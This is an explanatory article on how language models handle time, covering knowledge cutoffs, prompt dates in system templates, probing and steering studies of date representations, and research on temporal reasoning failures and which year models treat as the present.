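# How language models represent time, the recency of facts and their own knowledge cutoff

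## The different dates involved when a model answers a question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing collected up to some date, then releases it for people to use for months or years. The model's knowledge stays as training left it, and the program has no internal clock to track the time that has passed. Researchers study how a model represents dates, which year it treats as the present, where its knowledge ends, and how accurately it reports that cutoff. These questions matter when people ask a model who holds an office or what a product costs, and when researchers need to be sure that the answers to a test were not in its training data.

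At least six dates are relevant to a model's answer, and they can be years apart, though people usually speak of "the cutoff" as if each model had only one.

### Where a model's information about time comes from

Models read and write in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for one of its recent models, equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, so a token averages a little over half a word. A full date usually takes up several tokens. As the model processes tokens, it computes activations, the internal numbers that represent the text.

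Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across all the collected text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, including most of its information about time, though in an indirect form. A news story may have a date at the top, while a web page may say "last year" without giving the year. An article from 2019 and an article from 2026 can name different people as head of the same company, and the model learns from both, but nothing in the prediction task marks the newer article as current.

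Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants. It is part of post-training, the stage after pre-training, which also includes other methods such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic (2026) says each of its recent models went through "substantial post-training". Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to name a particular cutoff when a user asks, or to hedge about recent news. Anthropic also lists text generated by other models among its training data. If those models had older cutoffs, their text presumably contains some outdated information.

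After training, a model can receive new information only as text. Much of it comes in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The user's message may also mention a date or an event. If the model has a search tool, it can write a query, which the surrounding software runs before adding the results to the text the model is reading. A clock tool works the same way. None of this changes the trained model, so each new conversation starts from the same stored knowledge unless the software carries something over from an earlier one.

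Developers sometimes use the system prompt to supply facts that training missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the prompt of Claude Opus 5, a model whose reliable knowledge runs to May 2026. It describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. According to the prompt, Opus 5 knows of these events "only from this notice". The facts that developers need to supply change as the training data becomes more recent. An earlier Claude prompt included language to counter the model's tendency to deny that Donald Trump was president. Willison found that Anthropic had dropped that language for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge reached January 2026.

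### The dates that "the cutoff" runs together

The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes as the end of a model's training data. Developers report it in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives an exact day, 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives only the month and publishes two dates, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data, so someone looking up the model's cutoff could find either date, depending on the page.

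A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends. If a developer stops collecting text in July, the collected text includes years of commentary on the previous decade but only a few weeks on June.

The effective cutoff is the date after which a model's knowledge of some kind of fact declines. Researchers have to estimate it by testing the model. It can differ between kinds of fact, since a model may have read a great deal about elections up to the last month of its training data and very little about new versions of a programming library. Anthropic publishes a similar date, the reliable cutoff, but it is the company's own judgement and is the same for every subject.

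The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. A model has no direct access to a record of its training files, so the date may come from fine-tuning, from writing about earlier models, or from the system prompt.

The other three dates are unrelated to the contents of the training data. The release date is the day the developer makes the model available. It always comes after the stated cutoff, sometimes long after. Google's reference table, *Gemini models*, lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a latest update of November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The prompt date is the date that appears in the text the model receives, usually in the system prompt. The day of use is the day somebody asks the question. The prompt date and the day of use should match, and often do.

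Confusing these dates can spoil a study. Researchers usually rely on stated cutoffs to find test material that a model cannot have seen. For *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose 200 research papers that first became public after 31 August 2025, later than every cutoff reported for the models they were testing, and they excluded newer models. This is reasonable, because a stated cutoff is the latest date a model's training data could come from, provided the developer has reported it correctly. But it would be a mistake to assume that a model knows whatever happened before its stated cutoff.

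### One model on a timeline

Fable 5.1 makes a convenient example because Anthropic publishes most of the dates. Suppose that someone puts questions to it on 5 December 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases an earlier model, Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 because of export controls |
| 30 June 2026 | Stated cutoff of Fable 5.1 (end of June); the US government lifts the controls |
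| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | Release date of Fable 5.1 |
| 5 December 2026 | Day of use |

The model's knowledge was two months old when the model was released, and it is a little over five months old on the day of use. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its knowledge will be fourteen months old.

Fable 5.1 should be able to recall who won the 2024 US presidential election. The election took place well before the model's knowledge cutoff, a huge amount of text covers it, and the answer will not change. A question about this week's news needs search, and the wording makes that clear. If the prompt includes the current date, the model can also work out that its knowledge ends five months earlier.

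Some questions require both memory and the prompt. To say how long ago Fable 5 came out, the model needs the release date, 9 June, which may be in its training data, and today's date, which cannot be. If the prompt gives today's date, the model can answer "just under six months". Otherwise it has to guess the date, and a model that assumed it was still near the end of its training data would answer "a few weeks".

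Some questions are awkward because they look like the election question but, like the news question, need information newer than the model's training data. One example is the price of Anthropic's top public model. Anthropic's page for the older model, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and text collected in June 2026 could well include those figures. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, at $8 and $40. Nothing in the user's question refers to a time after June, and the model has an answer that was correct when it was written. That answer is now a superseded fact, meaning a statement that was once true but that a newer one has replaced.

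The export-control episode is even harder because the cutoff falls close to the end of it. Text collected up to the end of June could contain eighteen days of reports that Fable 5 was unavailable and almost nothing about its return. A model relying on that text alone might well answer no if asked in December whether Fable 5 is available. Fable 5.1 may not make this mistake, since Anthropic could supply a notice as it did for Opus 5.

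Anthropic tries to address the general problem with instructions in the Fable 5 system prompt, which appears in English on its Russian-language page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). When asked about current events or officeholders, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be out of date, and point the user to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check. This seems sensible, but it depends on the model recognising that a question might have a newer answer, which is less obvious for a price or a software command than for "Who is the prime minister?" Search does not remove the difficulty, because users of the Claude apps can switch it off, and a model may not search if it doesn't recognise that its answer could be out of date.

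### What a prompt date looks like

The clearest examples come from open models, which anyone can download and run. These usually come with a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the text the model receives. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 shows a system prompt that opens with "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024", followed by an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The user then asks about the capital of France, a question that requires neither date. In one template of this type on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the cutoff line is fixed text, while the software fills in the date after "Today Date:".

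Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) looked at the templates of six open models in *The Date You Didn't Set* and found both a cutoff and a current date in each. The table gives the cutoff wording they report and shows how each template would write 5 December 2026.

| Model | Cutoff wording | Today's date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 | 05 Dec 2026 |
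| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | updated on 2023-10-01 | 2026-12-05 |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | Knowledge Cutoff Date: April 2024 | December 05, 2026 |
| gpt-oss 20B (OpenAI) | Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06 | 2026-12-05 |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | Knowledge Cutoff Date: June 2025 | 05 December 2026 |

Five of the six templates read the date from the clock of the computer that runs them when a request is made. The model therefore receives different text if the same question is asked on two different days, which can change test scores even on questions unrelated to time. The exception is Llama 3.1, whose template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the person running it supplies a date. Someone who runs it without supplying one in December 2026 gives the model a date more than two years old.

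The date can also be lost. Granite and Mistral put the date in a default system message, so a developer who writes their own system message replaces the default and could easily remove the date without noticing. A company that runs the model on its own servers may add a date that the developer never sees.

In the Claude apps, the system prompt gives the model's cutoff and the current date in the same sentence. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff at the end of January 2026 and asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the present. The present is written as a placeholder, which Anthropic's software replaces with the current date and time. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the same sentence in the Fable 5.1 prompt, with June in place of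 January. The placeholder appears only once, a few lines from the end. He thinks this position makes sense because of caching, which lets a provider store its processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it as long as that part stays the same. Anthropic publishes these prompts only for its web and mobile apps, and Willison points out that some parts of them remain unpublished.

### Three questions to keep apart

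The effective cutoff describes how recent a model's knowledge from training is, separately for each kind of fact. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked how recent its knowledge is. An operator may be able to change that answer by editing one line of the system prompt, but the edit doesn't change the model's knowledge. The date a model treats as today depends on the prompt date, if there is one and the model uses it, and otherwise on whatever estimate of the present date resulted from its training.

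A model can do well on one of these dates and badly on another. Llama 3.1 with its default template can correctly report a cutoff of December 2023 because the prompt states it, while the current date given on the next line is wrong by more than two years. Fable 5.1 without a system prompt still has knowledge of early 2026, but it can't reliably tell whether the current month is September or December.

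The same wrong answer can also have different causes. If a model names a former minister as the current one, its training data may not have mentioned the successor. Or the data may have included the successor, but the model is answering as if it were still an earlier year. A search would help in the first case, and a correct date in the prompt might be enough in the second.

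## How dates are encoded inside a model and how well it reasons with them

A correct date in the prompt can help only if the model connects it with what it learned in training, which depends on how the model's activations represent dates. Researchers study this by reading dates off the activations, or by altering the activations and checking whether the answers change. Models encode a lot of information about dates but often fail to use it, particularly when they must answer immediately.

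### Reading dates from activations

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a year, from a larger model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is too simple to store historical facts itself, so if it gives roughly the right year for names that were not in its training data, the activations must contain that year in a fairly direct form.

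Later studies build on *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark ran names through Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations, and they trained a separate probe for every layer. Three of their datasets concerned time: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

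Suppose that A is a table with one row of activations for each name, Y is the list of true dates and W is the list of weights. The method they used, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the total squared error. The other term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty matters because each name comes with between 4,096 and 8,192 activations, enough for an unrestrained probe to memorise much of its training data. The best weights have an exact formula,

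W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. To date a new name, the researcher multiplies its activations by W.

R² measures how accurate the probe's dates are. It compares the probe's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average date. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The table gives R² for names outside the probe's training data. It also shows the scores of a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can learn curved relationships. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

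| Model | Probe | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama 2 13B | Linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama 2 70B | Linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe scores at most 0.014 higher than the linear one, which suggests that these models represent dates along a nearly straight line. Scores are higher for larger models, and they rise through the first half of a model's layers and then level off.

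These scores are good, but the probe can still get the year wrong. If the headlines are spread evenly over the period, an R² of 0.746 corresponds to a typical error of about a year and a half. For historical figures, whose dates cover many centuries, the typical error is probably a century or more.

A probe could also score well if the model had no scale of time, only separate categories such as "from the 1970s" that the probe learns to convert into dates. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole century, decade or year out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other names that the probe placed closer to the true date than the right name, which would be 0.5 under random guessing. For historical figures in the 70B model, the error was 0.115 with every century in the training data and 0.119 for a century the probe had not seen. This makes simple categories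 unlikely, though a finer hierarchy of them could still produce the result. The scale was less consistent across types of work. The error rose from 0.159 to 0.271 when the probe had to date a type missing from its training data, such as books.

### How models judge the distance between years

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, studied years themselves instead of dated names. They asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a million ratings per model. They treated one minus the rating as the distance between two years and checked which of three formulas best predicted that distance.

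The log-linear distance between years i and j, |log i − log j|, treats them as ordinary numbers. The Levenshtein distance treats them as strings and counts how many characters have to change to turn one into the other. The reference-log-linear distance takes the logarithm of each year's distance from a reference year R, set at 2025. It then subtracts one logarithm from the other if both years fall on the same side of R and adds them if they don't.

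An example shows how much the formulas differ. Both pairs below are five years apart.

| Pair | Log-linear | Levenshtein | Reference-log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2020 | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1820 and 1825 | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.025 |

With 2025 as the reference year, five recent years count about 28 times as much as five years in the 1820s. Similarly, under the Weber–Fechner law, people notice a given difference in weight or brightness less as the weight or brightness increases.

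The reference-log-linear distance gave the best fit for six of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For the Llama model, R² was 0.58, against 0.49 for the log-linear distance. When the researchers called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the log-linear distance fitted most models best. So the word "year" seems to make models use a different scale that compresses remote years in both directions.

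I would be cautious about taking this as evidence of a sense of the present, if only because the distance centred on 2025 was also the best fit for GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers.

The researchers also chose 2025 as the reference year in advance. When they estimated it from the ratings, by finding where each model rated neighbouring years least alike, they got 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These are not necessarily the years the models treat as the present.

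The training text could explain the compression, since writers have recorded many distinct events for 2015, few for 1615 and none for 2415. Li and colleagues found that three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, also crowd the distant past and the future together. The uneven record would also explain why the chat models rated two future years as more alike than two past ones.

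In the ten open models, between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers responded much more strongly when the same digits followed "Year" than when they followed "Number". In the larger models, the average activation of these neurons was lowest near a recent year and rose for earlier and later years. Probing showed that early layers mostly encode a year's numerical size, while its distance from 2025 becomes easier to read in later layers.

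### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to this evidence is that a probe can find information the model never uses, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and seeing whether its output changes too.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tests whether Llama 2 7B uses the neurons that track dates. The activation of one such neuron had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade, and set the neuron to a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also set another time neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text. Nine of the ten predictions that worsened most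 were in passages about pop music, often just before the name of an album. So the model does use these neurons, but the evidence covers very few of them, and some may have more to do with pop music than with dates in general.

Steering is a broader intervention, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, had models perform the same tasks in the character of someone from a past era and in a modern character. The difference between the average activations gave them a direction, v, from the present towards that era. They then changed the activations h at a layer to

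h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activations and λ is between 0.05 and 0.15, so the push is 5% to 15% of that size. More elaborate versions mixed in activations from real historical texts and fitted a smooth curve through the eras, which made it possible to target points between them.

Steering obviously changes the model's style. Qwen2.5 14B, steered towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". To see whether the model's knowledge shifted too, the researchers checked the people and things it named. With the simplest method, 34% came from after the target era and 36% suited it. With the curve and the real texts, the figures were 26% and 61%. (The two shares should add up to 100% by definition but don't, perhaps because some outputs named nothing datable.) Results varied a lot between samples, and Llama 3.1 8B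 and Gemma 2 9B did better with the simplest method.

Steering therefore changes more than spelling, but it is weak evidence about dates. An and colleagues used only four eras, and the latest one in English runs from 1700 to the present, so the curve cannot show whether a model distinguishes 1994 from 1995. Style and period are also hard to separate. When the researchers removed the main components of style from the direction for the oldest era, the model mentioned more things from later periods, so the direction partly represents old-fashioned writing. A more precise intervention, which links a year in the activations to the model's verb tense, is relevant to the question of which year a model treats as the present.

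### How a year selects a fact

Most users care mainly about whether a year in the question leads the model to the right fact. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a few "temporal heads" that mattered for questions such as who was president of South Korea in a given year, but not for timeless facts such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. They then switched these heads off. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for the two kinds of fact, and a standard accuracy score (F1) for general trivia.

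| Model | Heads switched off | Year-specific facts | Timeless facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is specific to time, which is impressive for one or two heads, but it is limited, since between 73% and 88% of the original probability remains. The heads also responded, though less strongly, to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one example, Park and colleagues copied a head's output from prompts the model handled well into a prompt it got wrong, and the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the president at the time.

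Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, give a fuller account. They used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept only cases where the model gave the right answer for both years. By blocking attention between particular tokens, they found that the year affects the answer in two ways:

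- In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the name take in the year. The activations at the end of the name come to represent something like "Ronaldo in 2010".
- From the middle layers onward, the last token of the prompt takes in the year directly. The upper layers then turn this into a preference for one answer.

The two effects are roughly additive, and most questions involve both. Their relative size depends on the fact, with the route through the name accounting for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

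To check the first of these, the researchers took the activations at the end of the name from the 2010 prompt and put them into the 2020 prompt. The 2010 team became more likely and the 2020 team less likely, while teams from other years hardly changed. A general shift between the two years, estimated from other people and organisations, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So although a model may well have a single direction for time, it relies mostly on the combination of the specific subject and year when it recalls a fact.

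One of their results seems to conflict with the evidence for temporal heads, but the two may be compatible. They selected heads whose attention to the name changed more with the year than with the type of question, and removed the information those heads carried from the name to the end of the prompt. This changed the model's answer in only 2% to 5% of cases, fewer than with comparable heads chosen at random. Park and colleagues, however, switched off whole heads, and the temporal heads they found attended to the year and the name together. The results are compatible if the temporal heads help to combine the year and the name at an earlier stage.

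The causal tests are fairly good evidence against the objection when the year is written in the question, at least for small models and facts they know. They provide much less evidence about whether a model uses the finely ordered scale that a probe can extract. Models' performance on reasoning tasks is a reason to doubt that they always use it.

### Three kinds of reasoning about time

Date arithmetic means working out one date from another, or the gap between two dates. Event ordering means deciding which of two events happened first. Judging elapsed time means estimating how long something took or how long ago it happened, even when one or both dates are unknown.

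*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4. In one example, a model named Fiorentina as Bernardo Corradi's football team in 2006, but answered Inter Milan when the question replaced "2006" with "17 years ago". Across a sample of 3,000 questions, Llama 3.1 lost half of its correct answers after this kind of rewording, and GPT-4 lost 30%. The researchers counted back from the year each model gave as the current one, and checked that the models could work out what year it was five years ago. The difficulty seems to come from combining the subtraction with recall.

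Performance was worse on ordering events. A typical question is whether Albania and Croatia joined NATO before Ecuador declared independence from Spain. Llama 3.1 gave the right year for 52.8% of events when asked for a date, but did no better than chance at ordering two events a century apart. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the gap between events, from 53.5% for events in the same year to 86.6% for events a century apart. Llama's result is close to what we would expect from the objection to probes, since the model could often give the dates but still failed to compare them.

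Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families how long each of 68 tasks would take them. The models overestimated by a factor of four to seven, typically predicting minutes for work that took seconds, presumably because they had learned from text how long such tasks take people.

### Tokenisation or representation

Models may reason badly about dates because they receive them split into awkward pieces. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compares this explanation with another, the quality of the model's internal representation. The researchers took 750 English questions from three existing datasets, translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and put each into four date formats, some of which used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. The resulting 15,000 questions covered date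 arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

To measure how badly a tokeniser breaks up a date, they used a score from 0 to 1:

F = 0.2 × split + 0.2 × delimiter + 0.1 × extra tokens + 0.5 × divergence

"Split" is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up a unit such as "2034", and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator. "Divergence" measures how far the pieces depart from a sensible division into year, month and day. The weights come from people's ratings of how serious each kind of damage is. Gemma 3 splits all numbers into single digits but keeps "October" whole, and "October 10, 2034" scores 0.53. It breaks the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces, which raises the score to 0.78. The measure is imperfect, since "10 October 2034" scores 0.75 even though Gemma divides it into the same pieces apart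 from the comma.

To study the internal representation, they trained linear probes to read the year, month and day from the activations, and used R² to measure how well the model arranges these values along a line. The table shows how each measure correlated with accuracy, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Language | Fragmentation and date arithmetic | Linearity and accuracy on all tasks |
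|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | weak | 0.75 |
| German | weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers showed the same pattern. More fragmentation was associated with lower accuracy in Arabic and Hausa but made almost no difference in English, German and Chinese, where linearity was the better predictor.

The averages do not show that tokenisers treat Hausa worse than English. For ordinary Gregorian dates, Gemma 3 has an average fragmentation of 0.33 in Hausa and 0.44 in English. Fragmentation seems to do more harm in Hausa because the models have seen so little Hausa text, with about 0.3 GB in a standard web collection against 300 GB of English. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that a model learns to reassemble English dates after seeing their fragments often enough.

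Of the date components, the year's linearity usually predicted accuracy best, especially in English and Chinese. The paper's explanation is that years form one ordered sequence that most calculations depend on, whereas months and days depend more on each language's names and formats. Another, simpler reason is probably that years keep increasing while months and days repeat, so that December is next to January. A straight line fits a cycle poorly, so a linear probe may understate how well a model represents months.

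Models know less about months and days than about years. In Wallat and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of events and the right full date for 56.3%, while Llama 3.1 fell from 52.8% to 13.0%. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024) tested which of the 24 months in 2022 and 2023 models rated most probable for each of 1,150 events. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly 39.74% of the time, against about 4% by chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, lowered its score to 34.61% and Gemma 2 27B's from 30.96% to 17.57%. Much writing about an event gives the year but not the day, so some of the gap between years and full dates is probably due to missing information rather than a fault in how the model stores it.

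The tokenisation study's evidence is only correlational, and two languages are not enough to represent every language with little training text. The models also had to answer without step-by-step working, which may explain some strange rankings, such as Qwen3 14B averaging 16.8% while the much smaller Qwen3 4B averaged 41.5%.

### When changing the year changes nothing

A model can also ignore the date. Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral 7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it correctly named Nawaz Sharif. It gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the model prefers the most popular answer. This tendency may also contribute when a model names a former office-holder as the current one.

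They then changed the year in 3,000 questions and counted how often each model still gave the answer to the original. GPT-4 answered 43.1% of the original questions correctly and gave the original answer to 13.3% of all the questions after a one-year shift. For Jamba 1.5, the share fell less, from 38.5% to 21.7%. Some of these repeated answers are still correct, since a person who was prime minister in one year is often prime minister in the next. The results for longer shifts are harder to trust because five of the six models have exactly the same score for a ten-year shift as for a one-year shift, which looks like an error in the table.

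When the year was removed from the questions, the models lost only 40% to 48% of their correct answers, so many questions that appear to test knowledge of a date don't require it. Moving the year to the front of the question helped every model slightly, by 0.6% to 4.8%. A plausible reason, based on the work of Niwa and colleagues, is that these models process text from left to right, so a year can affect how they represent a name only if it comes before the name.

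Most of these failures come from models that are now old or small. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, and many can run code, which makes date arithmetic short and reliable. They have largely overcome errors in date arithmetic in English and other well-covered languages. They can also easily order two famous events once they have written down both dates. Models that know the facts no longer typically ignore the year, and even the 7 to 8 billion parameter models that Niwa and colleagues studied could change their answers with the year in the cases the researchers selected. However, reasoning cannot supply the month of an obscure event if the model never learned it, or reveal how much time has passed since the last message.

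### Noticing that time has passed

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes the time a model spends waiting for the user from the time it spends writing. A model does no computation while it waits, so it can't register the wait. While it writes, it could in principle estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced. At 50 tokens per second, for example, 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds. But the model would need an estimate of its own speed, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is.

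Models do not seem to use this clock well. Garikaparthi gave them pairs of tasks in which the more complex-sounding task was not the slower one, and GPT-5 picked correctly only 18% of the time. When models estimated how long a task had taken after finishing it, they were off by about a factor of ten in either direction. In longer, multi-step jobs, where an agent might have to plan around a deadline, errors were five to ten times the true duration.

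Supplying the time as text is easy and can help. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job against a real deadline. Some received an update on the remaining time at every turn, which changed the outcomes. The researchers conclude that agents, which have no clock, often fail to keep track of elapsed time on their own.

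Models may not take the time into account even when they have it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) introduced TicToc, a set of conversations in which an agent can call tools. The researchers kept the earlier timestamps fixed, varied the gap before the user's next message, and compared the agent's decision to call a tool with what people preferred. For example, someone who asks about a share price again after ten seconds probably doesn't need a new lookup, but after three hours they do. The 18 models tested often misjudged whether a new call was needed, sometimes relying on old results and sometimes repeating calls unnecessarily.

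Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) concerns conversations that resume after a break, with no message explaining what happened in between. If a user mentions a job interview scheduled for Tuesday and returns on Thursday, the model can tell from the timestamp that the interview date has passed, but not whether the interview took place or how it went. Ideally, the model would ask about it rather than offer more help with preparation or assume that it went well.

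## Which year a model takes to be the present

A model with no date in its prompt still has to choose between "there was" and "there will be", and when someone asks what year it is, it has to name a year or decline to answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year implied by a model's choice of tense with the year the same model gives when asked. In fine-tuned models, the two are usually about the same and close to the end of the training data. But a change that shifts one often doesn't shift the other, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for a model to believe that it is 2023.

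### Verb tense and direct questions

The associative current year is the year at which a model's verb tense switches from past to present or future. To find it, the researchers give the model the words "In [year] there", try each year in a range, and record the probability of each possible next word. The associative current year is the first year y in the range for which

p_y(was) + p_y(were) < p_y(is) + p_y(are) + p_y(will)

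Present and future go together because English often uses a present verb for a future event, as in "In 2030 there is an election". On average, these five words took up more than 90% of the probability in every base model tested. (A base model is one that has been through pre-training only.)

The table works through an example with made-up probabilities.

| Year | was | were | is | are | will | Past total | Present or future total |
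|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 2022 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The past tense is still ahead in 2022 and falls behind in 2023, so this model's associative current year is 2023.

The declarative current year is the year a model names as the current one when prompted. To measure it, the researchers take the model's most probable answer to each of ten prompts, average the years and round to the nearest whole number. Base models only continue text, so they get unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is". Fine-tuned models get questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

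The average can mislead when answers are scattered. If nine prompts produce 2023 and one produces 2013, the declarative current year is 2022, which none of the prompts produced. Some prompts are also requests for a story that starts with the year, and a story can be set at any time. For these reasons, the spread across prompts matters as much as the average.

### How closely tense follows the training data

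The researchers measured the associative current year in 13 base models. They compared it with cutoff estimates from an older method (the "perplexity" column), which are based on how well a model predicts versions of the same text from different months.

| Model | Training data cutoff | Associative current year | Perplexity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B, GPT-NeoX 20B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | Mar 2020 |
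| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Mar 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | 2021 | Jan 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | 2022 | Feb/Mar 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | Jun 2023 | 2021 | Jun 2019 |
| OLMo2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2023 | Oct 2018 |
| OLMo2 7B | Dec 2023 | 2024 | Sep 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | Nov 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The associative current year has a mean error of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. Almost all of this advantage comes from the newer models. For the five models with a 2020 cutoff, the perplexity method is off by only six months.

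This test is less demanding than it might seem with 13 models, because their cutoffs fall in only two different years. Guessing 2023 for every model would give a mean error of 1.15 years, not much worse than 0.85. The lack of overlap between the two groups is more persuasive. The older models switch tense in 2019 or 2020, and the newer ones between 2021 and 2024.

Eight models switch too early, four switch in the right year, and only OLMo2 7B switches too late. This is probably because people keep writing about a year in the past tense long after it ends. If the data stops in December 2023, much of the text about 2022 was written before or during 2022, so present and future verbs can still outnumber past ones.

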